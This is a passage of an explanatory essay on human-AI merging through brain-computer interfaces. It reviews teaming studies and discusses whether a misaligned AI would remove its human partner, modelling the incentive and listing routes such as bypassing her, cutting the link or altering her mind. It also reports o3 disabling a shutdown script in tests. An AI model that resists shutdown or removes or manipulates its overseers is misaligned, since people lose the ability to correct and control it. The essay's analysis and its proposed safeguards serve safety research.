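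*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and compared human-AI teams with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the teams did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people working without AI, so using an AI can help someone even when the AI would do better alone.

The result depended strongly on which partner was better to begin with.

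| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People could usually tell when to accept the AI's advice if they were better than it at the task, but they often overruled it at the wrong moment if it was better. Explanations of the AI's answers did not reliably help. Those explanations conveyed much less than the understanding Sutskever wants to share, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who can see an AI's reasons will know when to trust it.

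Studies of doctors have found both patterns. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025, Goh and colleagues studied 92 doctors' decisions about treatment and further tests. Doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

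In *Human-AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues got better results from combining doctors and AI. They took separate diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 cases and combined them by a fixed rule, instead of having doctors work with a model. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, largely because doctors and models made different mistakes.

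Merging with the AI could destroy this advantage. If the mayor reviews the contract on her own, she may notice something the AI missed because she thinks differently, but if she has absorbed the AI's understanding, she is more likely to have absorbed its blind spots too. An inspector might therefore do best to form an opinion before connecting to the AI, then record how the connection changed it.

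These studies used older models and mostly measured average accuracy. But a supervisor who made many small decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if she prevented one catastrophe. Researchers could test this by hiding a few dangerous errors among thousands of harmless decisions and comparing how many a human-AI team and an AI alone each let through.

### When the person becomes the slow part

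niplav expects the balance within a merged system to change as AI improves. While the AI is less capable than its partner, its abilities limit what the two can do. Once it surpasses people at most of the task, the person becomes the bottleneck. She thinks more slowly, and the AI has to translate its increasingly unfamiliar ideas into ones she can use.

Suppose the mayor's AI negotiates a contract in ten minutes and she needs 380 minutes to review it, so each contract takes six and a half hours. An AI ten times faster would save only nine minutes per contract. A neighbouring town that used the faster AI and dropped the review could sign hundreds of contracts in six and a half hours. Its voters might prefer that until a contract went badly wrong. People could thus lose their role in such decisions without any AI trying to remove them.

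The computer scientist Hugo de Garis thought merging would become pointless for a similar reason. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he argued that computers could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would hardly matter. Kurzweil, who supports merging, had made the same argument in 2001, saying that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades. If the two halves of a hybrid started with equal power and the machine half doubled every year, the brain would provide one part in 1,025 of the total after ten years.

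But the human half of a hybrid could do little of the work and still be in control. A crane driver provides almost none of the force that lifts a steel beam but decides where it goes, because the crane has no aims of its own and engineers built it to respond to the controls. A hybrid would need a machine half that reliably did what its human half decided, and building one is the alignment problem again.

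Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola suggested in *Coalescing Minds* (2012) that an artificial extension of the brain could work on the same principles and gradually integrate with it. Such an extension might preserve more of the person's values than a connection to an unrelated AI would. But engineers would lose some of the freedom that lets them make separate AIs so capable.

### Would an AI remove its human partner?

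A badly aligned AI might have a reason to get rid of the person connected to it, because someone who can change its actions or goals could prevent it from achieving what it is pursuing. niplav calls getting rid of the person a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning a step that would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

Suppose the AI values completing its plan at *V* and expects its partner to block the plan with probability *p*. Her help is worth *h* to it, and removing her would cost *c*, including the risk that someone finds out. The AI would gain by removing her if

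*pV* > *h* + *c*.

Better understanding would make the mayor more likely to block a bad plan, which raises *p* and with it the AI's incentive to remove her. As the AI becomes more capable, it needs her less, so *h* falls. The AI could remove her without violence by sending decisions through another system or cutting off the connection. If the device could write to her brain, the AI might leave her in place and change her mind instead.

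The argument assumes that the AI's goals conflict with hers and that it can foresee and prevent her interference. niplav also treats the AI as a maximiser, a system that pursues its goal as far as it can, because there is no satisfactory mathematical account of the alternatives. An AI that stopped at "good enough" or had no lasting goals might have little to gain from removing anyone.

Some evidence suggests that an AI can interfere with human control without having a larger plan or a general wish for power. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown program so that it could go on solving maths problems, even when its instructions said to allow the shutdown. Training that rewards finishing tasks could explain this behaviour, which is still far from plotting against a human partner.

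*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes a way to reverse the incentive. It models an AI that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the AI learns that its plan is probably bad, so leaving the switch alone serves its own goal better. This result depends on the person usually being right and on the AI already caring about what the person wants. niplav concludes that merging with an AI through a brain-computer interface helps only if the AI was already aligned or is not a maximiser.

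An interface could still help people monitor an AI that is mostly aligned, provided their power to stop it does not depend on the interface. The mayor's town could require two officials to approve each large contract while disconnected from the AI, and keep the payment keys on a system the AI cannot reach. It would also need staff who could run the water supply by hand, because a right to switch off the AI is of little use if doing so cuts off the water. Each of these rules would raise *c* or give people a way to refuse, but they would also take time and money. A town competing with its neighbours would find the rules easier to keep if the neighbours had to follow them too.
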